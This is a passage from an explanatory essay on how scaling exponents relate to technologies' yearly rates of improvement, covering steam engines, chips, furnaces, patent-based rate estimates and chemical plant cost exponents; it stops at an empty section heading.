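# Scaling exponents and rates of improvement across technologies

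## Exponents, growth rates and how they are connected

A scaling exponent measures how strongly a technology's performance or cost responds to another quantity, such as the size of a furnace, the number of aircraft a factory has built, or the computing power used to train an AI model. A rate of improvement measures how fast performance rises from year to year. One hypothesis connecting the two is that some technologies improve faster than others partly because their performance responds more steeply to changes in design.

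The hypothesis has to account for wide differences in rates of improvement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found in historical data on 53 technologies that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at rates that differ from one technology to the next. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, list rates from about 0.03 a year for electric motors to 0.65 for optical telecommunication. Hybrid corn, a later addition to the data, is lower still at 0.012. These rates mean that motors gain about 3% a year and optical links about 92%. If those rates held for twenty years, the power of a motor per kilogram would not quite double, while the capacity of an optical link per dollar would grow some 450,000-fold.

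### What is being compared

Technologies as different as motors and optical cables are usually compared by technological domain, which Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define as a set of designed artifacts that use a specified body of knowledge to achieve a specific generic function. Technologies in the same domain must therefore share both a body of knowledge and a function. Incandescent bulbs and LEDs have the same function, but one heats a filament and the other passes current through a semiconductor, so they count as two domains. Processors and memory chips share most of their science but differ in function, so they are also two domains. Patent offices' own classes are unsuitable because, as Triulzi and Magee point out, each classification system relies on only one of the two criteria. *Technological improvement rate estimates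 for all technologies* (2020) applies both criteria to the whole US patent system and identifies 1,757 domains.

Performance also needs a definition under which size alone doesn't increase it. Two motors bolted together deliver twice the power of one, but the technology hasn't improved. Researchers therefore prefer intensive performance, which is useful output per unit of a limited resource such as mass, volume, time or money. Examples are watts per kilogram for motors and watt-hours per kilogram for batteries. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) adds that the measure should include the factors that affect the decision to buy, which for solar panels leads to watts per dollar.

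### Exponential trends and power laws

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. If q is performance in year t and q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, then

q = q₀ · e^(r(t − t₀)),

where e is about 2.718 and r is the rate of improvement. (Benson and Magee write k for the same thing.) Natural logarithms turn the curve into a straight line:

ln q = ln q₀ + r(t − t₀).

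The growth rate r is the slope of the logarithm of performance plotted against the calendar year. The plot is a straight line when performance improves by a constant percentage each year, and it flattens when that percentage falls.

The slope r is a continuously compounded rate, so the gain over a year is e^r − 1 rather than r. The difference is small for technologies that improve slowly and large for those that improve quickly.

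| Rate r, per year | Gain in one year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.0% | 23 years | 1.35-fold |
| 0.10 | 10.5% | 6.9 years | 2.7-fold |
| 0.20 | 22% | 3.5 years | 7.4-fold |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2.0 years | 33-fold |
| 0.50 | 65% | 1.4 years | 148-fold |
| 0.65 | 92% | 1.1 years | 665-fold |

Some papers report logarithmic rates as if they were annual percentage growth. Basnet and Magee write that domains improve at "3 to 65% annually", which is the logarithmic rate multiplied by 100. The fastest domain therefore improves by about 92% a year, not 65%. Logarithmic rates are still easier to calculate with. The product of two growing quantities grows at the sum of their logarithmic rates, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, r. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to r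 = 0.347, or 41% a year. Triulzi and Magee's slope for microprocessors between 1972 and 2006 is 0.363, a doubling every 1.9 years.

A power law connects two quantities without any mention of time. It has the form

y = c · x^a,

where c is a constant and a is the exponent. A given percentage change in x always changes y by the same percentage, whatever the starting point. The volume of a cube follows a power law in the length of its edge, with an exponent of 3: double the edge and the volume rises eightfold, whether the cube began as a die or as a warehouse. An exponent between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns (at 0.5, x must quadruple for y to double), and a negative exponent means that y rises as x shrinks. Logarithms straighten this curve too, but on both axes this time:

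ln y = ln c + a · ln x.

Here the slope is the exponent a. The two kinds of graph look alike and are easy to confuse, so it helps to check the horizontal axis first. Some writers, including Basnet and Magee in their abstract, also call the yearly rate r an exponent because it sits in the exponent of e. The two quantities differ in their units, since a rate of improvement is measured per year and the exponent of a power law is a pure number.

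### From an exponent to a rate

Suppose that performance Q depends on a single design parameter s, a quantity that designers change in order to improve performance, such as a length, and that the dependence is a power law with the design exponent A:

Q = c · s^A.

Take logarithms of both sides, which gives ln Q = ln c + A · ln s. Now let time pass. The constant c does not change, so any change in ln Q is A times the change in ln s. Per year:

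rate of improvement of Q = A × growth rate of s.

This identity connects exponents to yearly rates, and it can be derived without calculus. If s changes by a factor of f over a period, Q changes by a factor of f^A, and the logarithm of f^A is A times the logarithm of f. When smaller is better, both A and the growth rate of s are negative, so their product, the growth rate of Q, is positive.

For decades, computer chip manufacturers shrank the features on a chip in regular steps. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), from the semiconductor industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), states that each new generation of process, or node, shrinks features to about 0.7 of their former size. If each step takes two years, the growth rate of feature size is ln(0.7)/2, or about −0.178 a year.

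If performance depends on feature size with an exponent of −3, roughly the value expected from geometry for computations per second in a given volume, the rate of improvement is −3 × −0.178 = 0.535, or about 71% a year. With an exponent of −1, the same shrinkage gives 0.178, or just under 20%. As a check on the larger figure, 0.7 to the power −3 is 2.92, so performance nearly triples in two years, and the square root of 2.92 gives a yearly factor of 1.71. Tripling the exponent triples the logarithmic rate but more than triples the yearly percentage. The 0.7 is rounded. The ITRS target is to halve feature size over two nodes, which makes each step 0.707 and lowers the faster rate slightly, to 0.52.

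The identity holds under conditions that real technologies meet only roughly, such as a constant c. If a better material raises performance at every size, c has its own growth rate, which adds to performance's growth rate. If performance depends on two parameters, its growth rate includes the sum of each parameter's exponent times that parameter's growth rate.

The other condition is that s itself must change exponentially. Otherwise, a constant exponent does not produce an exponential rise in performance. For example, a vessel that starts 100 units wide and gains 10 units every year widens by 10% in the first year but by only 5% in the year after it reaches 200. With a fixed exponent, the rate of improvement falls accordingly. The exponential growth therefore has to come from something other than the power law. In Basnet and Magee's model, it comes from a common pool of technical ideas that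 grows exponentially, and the design exponent only determines how much that growth improves performance in each domain.

### Three exponents to keep apart

The same arithmetic applies to three exponents that come from separate lines of research:

- The design exponent (A) is the power with which performance responds to a design parameter such as a linear dimension.
- The experience exponent (w) is the power with which unit cost falls as cumulative production rises, a regularity that carries the name Wright's law after a 1936 study of aircraft.
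- The compute exponent (a) is the power with which an AI model's reducible error, meaning the part above a floor that no amount of training removes, falls as the computing power for its training rises.

The sizes of design exponents and experience exponents can't be compared directly. A design exponent of 3 relates performance to a length, while an experience exponent of 0.3 relates cost to a count of units. Notation also varies between works. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses r for the growth of production, whereas most work on technological domains needs a symbol for the growth of performance.

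### Why an exponent alone fixes no rate

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) says that the exponent linking cost to cumulative production "characterizes the rate of improvement". This is true of improvement relative to cumulative production, but the exponent can badly mislead about improvement per year. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an experience exponent of 0.32. With that same exponent, cost falls by 10.6% a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, but by 1.1% a year if it doubles every twenty years.

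Lafond and colleagues show that when production grows at a constant rate, the trend of cost over time equals the exponent multiplied by that growth rate. In that case, it is impossible to tell from cost data whether cost fell because production grew or because time passed.

Chips show the same dependence with the design exponent. ITRS estimated that manufacturers reduced feature size by about 16% a year between 1995 and 2001, and expected the pace to fall back to about 11% as the interval between nodes lengthened from two years to three. With the exponent constant at −3, this slowdown lowers the rate of improvement from 0.535 to 0.357, or from 71% a year to 43%.

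The shrinkage has now slowed much further. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the projections of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chipmakers. The spacing between neighbouring transistor gates is about 48 nanometres in the present generation. Imec expects it to fall to 42 nanometres around 2030–31 and then stay there until after 2035–36. That initial decline is a growth rate of roughly −0.03 a year, which would give an improvement of about 9% a year if the exponent were −3. While gate spacing is flat, it contributes no improvement, whatever the exponent.

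Density still rises in imec's plan because designers can also shrink the standard cells from which they build circuits. Over the same five years, imec expects cell height to fall from about 98 to 64 nanometres. The usual proxy for a cell's area is its height times the gate spacing, so density has an exponent of −1 in each. Gate spacing contributes zero to the growth rate of density and cell height contributes 0.085, so density rises by about 9% a year.

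The names of the generations are misleading as measures of size. The label goes from "2 nm" today to "0.3 nm" in 2038, which looks like a growth rate of −0.16 a year, but gate spacing goes from 48 to 39 nanometres over the same period, or −0.017 a year. With an exponent of −3, the identity gives a rate of 0.47 for the label and 0.05 for gate spacing. In 2003, ITRS was already trying to clear up confusion over chips that manufacturers advertised as "90 nm" but whose closest metal wiring had a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 110 to 120 nanometres.

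The choice of input matters just as much when researchers infer an exponent from two trends by dividing the growth rate of performance by that of the input. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) finds that the output of AI patents and publications doubles every ten years, while computing resources double roughly every two. A hypothetical measure of AI performance that grows at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year would have an exponent of 2.9 relative to publications and 0.58 relative to computing, though the progress is the same. Neither exponent establishes that the input caused the progress.

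In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) tried patents, revenue and cumulative production as measures of effort across 28 domains, and found that the exponent depended on the measure. The trend of performance over time requires no measure of effort. An exponential trend fitted well in all 28 domains, whereas fewer than half showed an equally good power law against patents. In domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, multiplying the exponent by the growth rate of patents gave poor estimates of the rate of improvement, even though performance still improved exponentially.

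## How a technology's rate of improvement is measured

To measure a technology's rate of improvement, researchers first define the domain so that every performance figure describes the same function and body of knowledge. They then choose a metric, collect figures from as many years as they can, keep only those that set a record, and regress the natural logarithm of these figures on the year. The slope of the fitted line is the rate of improvement, r.

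Choosing the metric takes the most judgement. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, notes that a steam plant can improve in horsepower, in power for its weight or in thermal efficiency. He accepts only measures that engineers were clearly trying to raise, which excludes size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, prefers ratios of output to input over single measures such as transistor speed. A designer can often increase speed by using more power or money, and a ratio accounts for the extra input.

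The figures come from scientific articles, trade magazines and industry reports, and domains that improve slowly require data over a long period. Magee notes that Gordon Moore could see a tenfold change in about three and a half years of chip data, whereas an engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about 40 years to see the same change.

A series that keeps only the records follows the best performance available at each date. It also saves work, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) observe in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, because nobody has to track every product on the market. Lienhard's figures for steam engines are one example. The metric is thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work.

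| Year | Engine | Efficiency | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | Newcomen engine, redesigned by Smeaton | 1.08% | 0.08 |
| 1784 | Watt's double-acting engine, with cutoff | 3.01% | 1.10 |
| 1792 | Watt's Truro engine | 3.74% | 1.32 |
| 1804 | Hornblower's engine | 3.4% | no record, dropped |
| about 1819 | Best engine of Watt's lifetime | 5.67% | 1.74 |
| 1835 | Cornish mine engine | 12.7% | 2.54 |

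A line fitted to the five logarithms has a slope of 0.034, so efficiency rose by about 3.4% a year and doubled every 21 years. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithms (R² = 0.88).

With so few points, removing one can change the result substantially. Without the 1775 engine, the slope drops to 0.026 and the doubling time rises to 27 years. The result also depends on the statistical model. Ordinary regression assumes that records scatter independently around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, one of the methods covered in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). In a random walk, an unusually large gain in one year also raises the level of every later year. The natural estimate of the rate is then the average yearly change between the first and last points, which is 0.041 for the steam engines.

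### Rates in 28 domains

Triulzi and Magee published one performance series for each of the 28 domains that Magee and colleagues had studied, and for permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The series contain 398 values in total. They calculated rates using only the points that set a new record. Where a series was long enough, they also used only the years after 1976, to match the period their patent data covered.

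| Domain | Metric | Data | Rate r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 13 points, 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 0.93 |
| Wireless telecommunication | kilobits per second | 15 points, 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 0.86 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | resolution per second and per dollar | 6 points, 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 0.88 |
| Semiconductor memory | transistors per chip | 20 points, 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 0.98 |
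| LED lighting | lumens per lamp | 15 points, 1972–2009 | 0.362 | 0.97 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 7 points, 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 35 points, 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| Batteries | watt-hours per kilogram | 13 points, 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kilogram | 24 points, 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 0.82 |
| Milling machines | horsepower per millimetre of error | 6 points, 1939–2012 | 0.034 | 0.96 |
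| Electric motors | watts per kilogram | 11 points, 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 0.84 |

The 28 rates fall into two groups, with none between 0.156 and 0.24. Of the thirteen domains above this gap, all but LED lighting and 3D printing store, transmit, process or capture information, or make the chips that do so. The fifteen domains below it mostly convert, store or carry energy, or work with materials, but they also include camera sensitivity and telecommunication over electrical cables.

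The table's series are getting old, so the rates of improvement it shows may differ from current ones. The series for optical telecommunication ends in 2002 and the one for motors in 1993. INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford, is preparing a public resource on technological change, which will cover the energy transition and the spread and performance of AI. Our World in Data will host it.

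### How the metric changes the rate

The logarithmic rates of multiplied quantities add, so a metric built from many improving quantities rises faster than one built from few. The metric for 3D printing is printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. Its rate of 0.376 is the sum of five improvements, which average 0.075 each. The metric for motors, watts per kilogram, contains only two quantities. Some of the difference in rates between domains therefore comes from how researchers built the metrics, but not all of it, since optical telecommunication reaches 0.651 with three quantities.

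Two metrics for the same technology can improve at very different rates. In computing, Triulzi and Magee find a rate of 0.33, or 39% a year, for computations per second between 1943 and 2007. Lienhard reports a series for 1945 to 1970 that divides the number of bits by the time for one addition, and its rate works out at 0.92, or 151% a year. For incandescent bulbs, lumens per watt rose at a rate of 0.062 between 1880 and 1960, while lumen-hours per dollar rose at 0.045 between 1883 and 1990. The periods differ in both pairs, so the metric may not explain the whole difference in rates.

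Estimates of the rate of improvement can differ even for nominally the same metric. Benson's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, puts the improvement in energy stored per kilogram of battery at about 3.4% a year. Triulzi and Magee's rate for watt-hours per kilogram is 0.07, or 7.3% a year. Over thirty years, the energy stored per kilogram would nearly triple at the lower rate and increase about eightfold at the higher one. The estimates most likely differ because they use different data points or years.

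Some published metrics are also not fully intensive. The aircraft metric is passengers times miles per hour, which rises when a manufacturer simply builds a larger plane.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites Magee and colleagues for the finding that the rate within a domain is roughly the same whichever productivity metric one uses. This may well be true of similarly constructed metrics, such as output per kilogram and output per litre, but it can't be true of every pair, because multiplying a metric by another improving quantity always produces a metric with a higher rate of improvement.

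### Whether the rate stays constant

A single value of r is a good summary only if the rate holds steady. A high R² is weak evidence that it does, because an accelerating series can also lie close to a straight line.

Magee found exponential progress in more than 40 long-term cases, at about 1% to 45% a year. Progress is often expected to follow an S-curve instead, fast in the middle and flat at the end, but when Magee fitted such a curve to Moore's original data on chips, it gave a ceiling below 10,000 on a measure that had reached about a billion by 2008. Planning around Moore's forecast may have helped chipmakers keep to their schedule, but exponential trends evidently arise without such planning, since, according to Magee, nobody had made a comparable forecast for any of the other cases.

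Lienhard looked further back, at 14 technologies, and measured each one's improvement as the factor n by which its performance grows in thirty years, about the length of an engineer's productive life. The annual rate is then r = ln(n)/30. Mechanical clocks roughly doubled in accuracy every thirty years from 1400 to 1920, a rate of 0.022. The top speed of land vehicles rose at a rate of 0.021 from 1803 to 1965. Neither rate rose with industrialisation, and Lienhard concludes that a technology's rate of improvement does not change once engineers have begun to improve it in earnest.

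According to Lienhard, technologies that began before the 1830s improved at a rate of about 0.025 a year, and after that, the later a technology began, the faster it improved. The rate was 0.10 for low-temperature refrigeration (begun in 1860), 0.22 for the height reached by liquid-fuelled rockets (1926), and 0.71 for the number of components on an integrated circuit (1959).

Lienhard calculated that, if the trend continued, devices invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of e every eight months, a rate of 1.5 a year. Later measured rates are much lower. Among Triulzi and Magee's series that start in 1980 or after, the fastest is optical telecommunication at 0.651, while camera sensitivity, which starts in 1987, has a rate of 0.156. The comparison is rough because a series can start later than its technology. Selection may also explain part of the earlier acceleration. Benson and Magee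 suggest that a new technology survives to attract patents and study mainly when it improves faster than existing ones. If so, slow newcomers would be missing from the sample.

Lienhard's definitions also help keep the trend lines straight, because a slowdown or a jump ends a series instead of bending its line. Steam efficiency flattened after about 1850 as engines approached the limits set by materials and thermodynamics, and Lienhard treats the technology as complete from then on. The electrical and atomic clocks that overtook mechanical ones count as a replacement, with a trend of their own.

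Nagy and colleagues instead tracked each function as one technology replaced another. They used six series on information technology, covering storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, and the cost of each. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The computing technologies range from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and the storage technologies range from punch cards to optical disks.

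To test for a constant rate, they fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, and performance would become infinite at a finite date. The fit also allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next, which ordinary regression does not account for. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so the rate of improvement had been rising.

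The data were not enough to determine how the rate of improvement had risen. A curve made of two exponentials, the second steeper than the first, scored better than the smooth curve in five of the six series on a criterion that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were small. The smooth curve reaches infinite performance at a finite date, and Nagy and colleagues found these dates far too uncertain to use. Since infinite performance is impossible, growth would have to depart from the curve before then. Nagy and colleagues also warn that a curve that fits the past may predict poorly.

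These results are compatible with Lienhard's. If each domain improves at a constant rate, but the domains that replace it improve faster, the record for the whole function will accelerate. Nagy and colleagues do not interpret the break in their two-part curves as a technological revolution, but it does mean that a constant r is a safer assumption for magnetic disks than for data storage in general.

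### Estimating rates from patents

Most technologies have no long-term record of performance measurements. In software and clinical medicine, researchers have rarely measured performance over decades. Patents cover nearly every technology, so Benson and Magee looked for features of a domain's patents that correlate with a high measured rate of improvement.

Benson and Magee first needed a set of patents for each of the 28 domains. At the time, US patents carried codes from both an American and an international classification, and the overlap between a suitable class from each identifies a domain fairly cleanly. The set for milling machines, for example, contains the patents with both the American code 409 and the international code B23C. They then computed ten measures for each set, using patents issued between 1976 and mid-2013.

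The best single indicator of a domain's rate of improvement was the average number of citations that its patents receive from later patents within three years of publication. This average ranged from 1.8 to 4.6 across the 28 domains and had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement. Benson and Magee randomly split the domains into halves ten times to check whether a few unusual domains were responsible for the correlation. It varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Citations to scientific literature had a correlation of only 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance.

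Adding the average publication year gives their best formula:

r = −31.197 + 0.0155 × (average publication year) + 0.141 × (citations within three years).

For an average domain, with a publication year of 2000.7 and 2.96 citations, the calculated rate is 0.23, the same as the average measured rate. The original article rounded the coefficient 0.0155 to 0.02, which would give the same domain a rate of about 9.3. Benson and Magee (2016) supplied the missing digits in *Correction*.

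The formula accounts for 64% of the variation in rates between domains. Benson and Magee estimate that even a perfect theory would account for only 80% to 84%, because the measured rates contain errors. They describe their estimates of those errors as subjective.

Later work replaced early citations with centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations linking other patents. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared possible predictors by repeatedly fitting a regression to half of the 30 domains and predicting the rates of the other half. The most reliable predictor was the centrality of the patents that a domain cites, and it too accounts for 64% of the variance.

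*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* extends the method to 1,757 domains, using a closely related measure:

r = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × a correction factor.

X is the average centrality of a domain's own patents three years after grant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction factor compensates for a bias introduced by converting from logarithms. Each 0.1 increase in X multiplies the estimate by 1.86. The coefficients come from the same 30 domains with measured rates, whose patents make up less than 15% of the US total.

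By this method, most technologies improve slowly. More than 60% of the domains have a rate below 0.125, and almost 83% have one below 0.25. Only 201 domains exceed 0.365, the rate the paper gives for integrated circuits. The slowest domains include candles, handles and clothes hangers. The twenty fastest all involve software, and the management of client-server networks has the highest rate, at 2.288.

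Estimates for individual domains are much less reliable than this overall picture. Triulzi and Magee list measured rates next to estimates from the earlier centrality formula, and 9 of the 30 estimates are wrong by more than a factor of two. The estimate for genome sequencing is 0.124, while the measured rate is 0.293. The estimate for hybrid corn is four times too high. The researchers derived the formula from these same 30 domains, so errors in other domains are likely to be larger.

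The software estimates are the most doubtful. None of the 30 measured domains is a software domain, and the fastest has a rate of 0.651. The software estimate of 2.288, which would mean a nearly tenfold improvement every year, is far above the measured rates on which the formula is based. The most similar measured domain is electronic computation, which has the most central patents of the 30. The earlier formula gives it a rate of 1.02, but its measured rate is 0.33. If that error is typical of domains with very central patents, the software rates are several times too high, though software would probably still rank among the faster domains.

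The top-ranked domain also changed between versions of the work. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which reports on a later version, lists systems for exchanging information across several channels as the fastest-improving domain, at 216% a year. According to MIT News, the researchers have founded a company to develop the method and applied for a patent on it, so they have a commercial interest in its reputation.

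Even an accurate patent-based estimate would not explain why a technology improves quickly. Benson and Magee call it "unacceptable" to conclude that the patent measures cause the improvement. Motors would not become lighter if engineers cited each other's patents more often. Fast improvement may instead raise the patent measures, since inventors in many fields have reason to build on a fast-improving technology, and their citations make its patents more central. A third factor may also raise both. Patent-based estimates are therefore a poor substitute for measured rates in testing whether design exponents matter.

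For the third factor, Benson and Magee compare the world's stock of science and inventions to a rising sea that is equally available to every domain. They suggest that domains differ in how well they turn it into performance, depending on how strongly a technology's components interact and how its performance responds to the scale of its features.

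## How design exponents are estimated

Basnet and Magee argue that technologies improve at different rates partly because their design exponents differ. To test this, researchers have to measure the exponents without using the yearly rate of improvement, because an exponent inferred from the rate would explain the rate by definition.

Engineers can derive an exponent from geometry and physics by working out how a device's output and its cost, mass or volume change when every length changes by the same factor. They can also estimate it from data on real designs of different sizes, by plotting the logarithm of performance against the logarithm of the design parameter and taking the slope of the fitted line. A derivation omits whatever the engineer chose to ignore, while a fitted slope reflects every difference between the designs, including those unrelated to size.

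### Furnaces, engines and chips

Basnet and Magee derive exponents for three technologies. For a blast furnace, the vessel in which steelmakers smelt iron ore, their metric is capacity per unit of cost. Capacity is proportional to the furnace's volume, or s³ if s is its linear size. Cost comes mostly from the shell, whose area is proportional to s². Performance is therefore

Q = s³ / s² = s,

and the design exponent A is 1. A furnace 10% larger in every direction produces about 10% more iron per dollar of construction cost.

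Basnet and Magee check this against a 1974 finding by the economist Bela Gold that doubling a blast furnace's capacity raises its cost by 60%. Capacity per dollar then rises by a factor of 2/1.6, or 1.25. Doubling the volume multiplies each length by the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. The exponent is therefore ln(1.25)/ln(1.26), or about 0.97.

The agreement is close, but Gold's finding tests only the relation between cost and capacity. The step from capacity to length still assumes that capacity is proportional to s³. The exponent is also sensitive to small errors in the cost figure. It would be 1.25 if doubling the capacity raised the cost by 50%, and 0.70 if doubling raised it by 70%.

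The same geometry applies to any container. Lipsey (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Non-Linear Scale Effects*, uses the example of a closed cube with sides of length s. It holds s³, needs 6s² of sheet material and has 12s of seams to weld. Material per unit of capacity therefore falls as 6/s, and welding falls faster, as 12/s². But Lipsey points out that a larger container may need thicker walls. If thickness rises in proportion to s, the material rises as s³ and the advantage of size disappears. This happens with a tank that holds gas at a fixed pressure, because the stress in its wall rises with its radius. Lipsey expects thickness to rise more slowly than this in most cases, with an exponent between 0 and 1.

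Basnet and Magee's second case is the combustion engine, with power per unit of volume as the metric. They assume that the engine generates power in proportion to its volume and loses heat in proportion to its surface, so net power is as³ − bs², where a and b are constants. Dividing by volume gives

Q = a − b/s.

Performance rises with size but levels off at a, so this is not a power law, and the exponent changes with size. The local exponent, the slope of the log-log curve at a given size, is h/(1 − h), where h is the share of gross power that the engine loses as heat. An engine that loses half its gross power has a local exponent of 1. If its size doubles, the lost share halves to a quarter, and the exponent drops to 0.33. Doubling the size again lowers it to 0.14. The average slope over this fourfold increase is 0.40, which describes neither the smallest engine nor the largest well.

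Basnet and Magee describe the gain as roughly linear in s when the lost share h, equal to b/(as), is small. Under their own formula, the gain is close to zero in that case, since an engine that loses little heat has little left to save. This matters because they then say that the exponent for chips is apparently three to four times the exponent for technologies such as engines. At a heat loss of 25%, the engine's exponent would be one-third, so an exponent of 3 for chips would be nine times as large.

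The derivation also leaves out engine speed. Power is the energy from each stroke times the number of strokes per minute, and large engines generally run more slowly than small ones because mechanical stress limits piston speed. If piston speed is the same at every size, an engine with twice the linear dimensions makes half as many strokes per minute. Power then grows with piston area, and power per litre falls roughly as 1/s, so the exponent is about −1 and small engines have the advantage.

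For computer chips, the metric is computations per second in a given volume, and s is the linear size of a transistor's features. Frequency is proportional to 1/s because smaller transistors switch faster. The number of transistors per unit of area is proportional to 1/s². Multiplying the two gives

Q = s⁻¹ · s⁻² = s⁻³,

so A is −3. Basnet and Magee add that the exponent may approach −4 if the vertical dimension shrinks as well, since more layers then fit into the same volume. This extra power only appears when the metric is performance per volume. Computations per second per square millimetre of silicon still follow s⁻³.

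An exponent of −3 requires twice as many transistors to do twice as much computing, but in practice a single processor gained less. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, breaks down the gains of chips made before 2000. Each generation raised frequency by about 40%. It also doubled the number of transistors, which allowed design improvements that raised performance by only about 41%, in line with Pollack's rule that performance rises with the square root of the number of transistors. Together, the two gains multiplied performance by about 1.97. If each generation shrank features to 0.7 of their former size, the exponent was ln(1.97)/ln(0.7), or about −1.9. The derived exponent of −3 is therefore better read as a limit for work that can be divided perfectly among all the transistors.

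### Growing and shrinking

The sign of the exponent shows whether designers should make a technology larger or smaller. In *Technology Change and the Rise of New Industries*, Funk separates technologies that benefit from being made larger, such as furnaces and engines, from those that benefit from being made smaller, such as integrated circuits. Magee writes in an endorsement of the book that technologies in the second group have seen "dramatic advances" and that finding more of these technologies is a major task for research managers.

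Geometry is one reason why making a technology smaller can improve it more than making it larger. A larger furnace benefits from a higher ratio of volume to surface, which rises with only the first power of length. When a chip's transistors shrink, the number that fit in the same area rises with the inverse square of their length, and each one also becomes faster, which adds a third power. This advantage does not extend to all small devices, because some gain density but not speed when they shrink.

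Technologies that benefit from larger units can also reach limits on unit size. *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies* (Wilson, 2009) traces the largest units built in several industries. The Boeing 707 of 1958 had a capacity of about 750,000 passenger-kilometres (the number of passengers times the range). The 747-300 of 1983 had about 7 million, more than nine times as much. The Airbus A380 reached 8.4 million in 2007, only 20% more after another 24 years. Nuclear units grew from 50 megawatts in 1956 to 1,300 within twenty years, but the largest since then, in 1984, reached only 1,500.

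### Exponents from cost data

Chemical engineers have the longest practical experience with fitted exponents, because they use them to estimate the cost of a new plant from that of an existing one. Their standard formula is

cost of B = cost of A × (capacity of B / capacity of A)ⁿ.

When engineers lack better information, they set the cost exponent n to 0.6. This is the "six-tenths rule", which Roger Williams described in the magazine *Chemical Engineering* in 1947. With this value, a plant with twice the capacity costs 52% more.

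The cost exponent n is not itself a design exponent, but it can be converted into one. If capacity is proportional to s³, then cost is proportional to s³ⁿ, and capacity per dollar has the exponent

A = 3(1 − n).

The furnace derivation gives n = 2/3, and Gold's 60% corresponds to n = 0.68. The six-tenths rule gives A = 1.2. For a plant with many different parts, s is only a notional length, defined as the cube root of capacity.

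The rule is an average over very different plants. Lecture notes from Seoul National University give a range of 0.5 to 0.85 for n, with an average of 0.6, and put the accuracy of the resulting estimates at 25% to 50%. Gas-compression plants with a lot of machinery have exponents of 0.8 to 0.9. For individual pieces of equipment, Lipsey quotes a sample of 288 types by the economist Dudley Jackson, in which the exponent averaged 0.656 with a standard deviation of 0.266. At that average, doubling the capacity raises the cost by 58%, since 2 to the power 0.656 is 1.58, rather than by about two thirds, as Lipsey says.

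| Equipment or plant | Cost exponent n | Extra cost of doubling capacity | Design exponent A, by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container, from geometry | 0.667 | 59% | 1.00 |
| Blast furnace, Gold's finding | 0.678 | 60% | 0.97 |
| Six-tenths rule | 0.60 | 52% | 1.20 |
| 288 types of equipment, average | 0.656 | 58% | 1.03 |
| The same sample, one standard deviation either side | 0.39 to 0.92 | 31% to 89% | 1.83 to 0.24 |
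| Gas-compression plants | 0.8 to 0.9 | 74% to 87% | 0.6 to 0.3 |

The average exponents are close to those expected from the geometry of a container, which is good evidence that a vessel's surface area determines much of its cost. Individual exponents vary enough that a design exponent of 1, though a reasonable guess for equipment in general, could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a particular type.

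Some of this spread comes from differences in plants' mix of components. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' guide *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering*, an engineer can estimate a plant's exponent by splitting its cost into components, working out how each should scale, and averaging the exponents, weighted by each component's share of the cost. A worked example of this kind in Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* gives an exponent of 0.64 ± 0.02. A large vessel lowers the average, while a bank of identical pumps raises it towards 1 because doubling the capacity means buying twice as many pumps.

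The average changes as the plant grows. Suppose half the cost of a plant comes from vessels with an exponent of 0.6 and half from pumps with an exponent of 1, which gives the plant an exponent of 0.8. At ten times the capacity, the vessels cost about four times as much and the pumps ten times as much, so the pumps make up 72% of the total and the plant's exponent rises to 0.89. As with the engine, a single power law is an approximation that works over a limited range of sizes.

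### Fitting a line to designs

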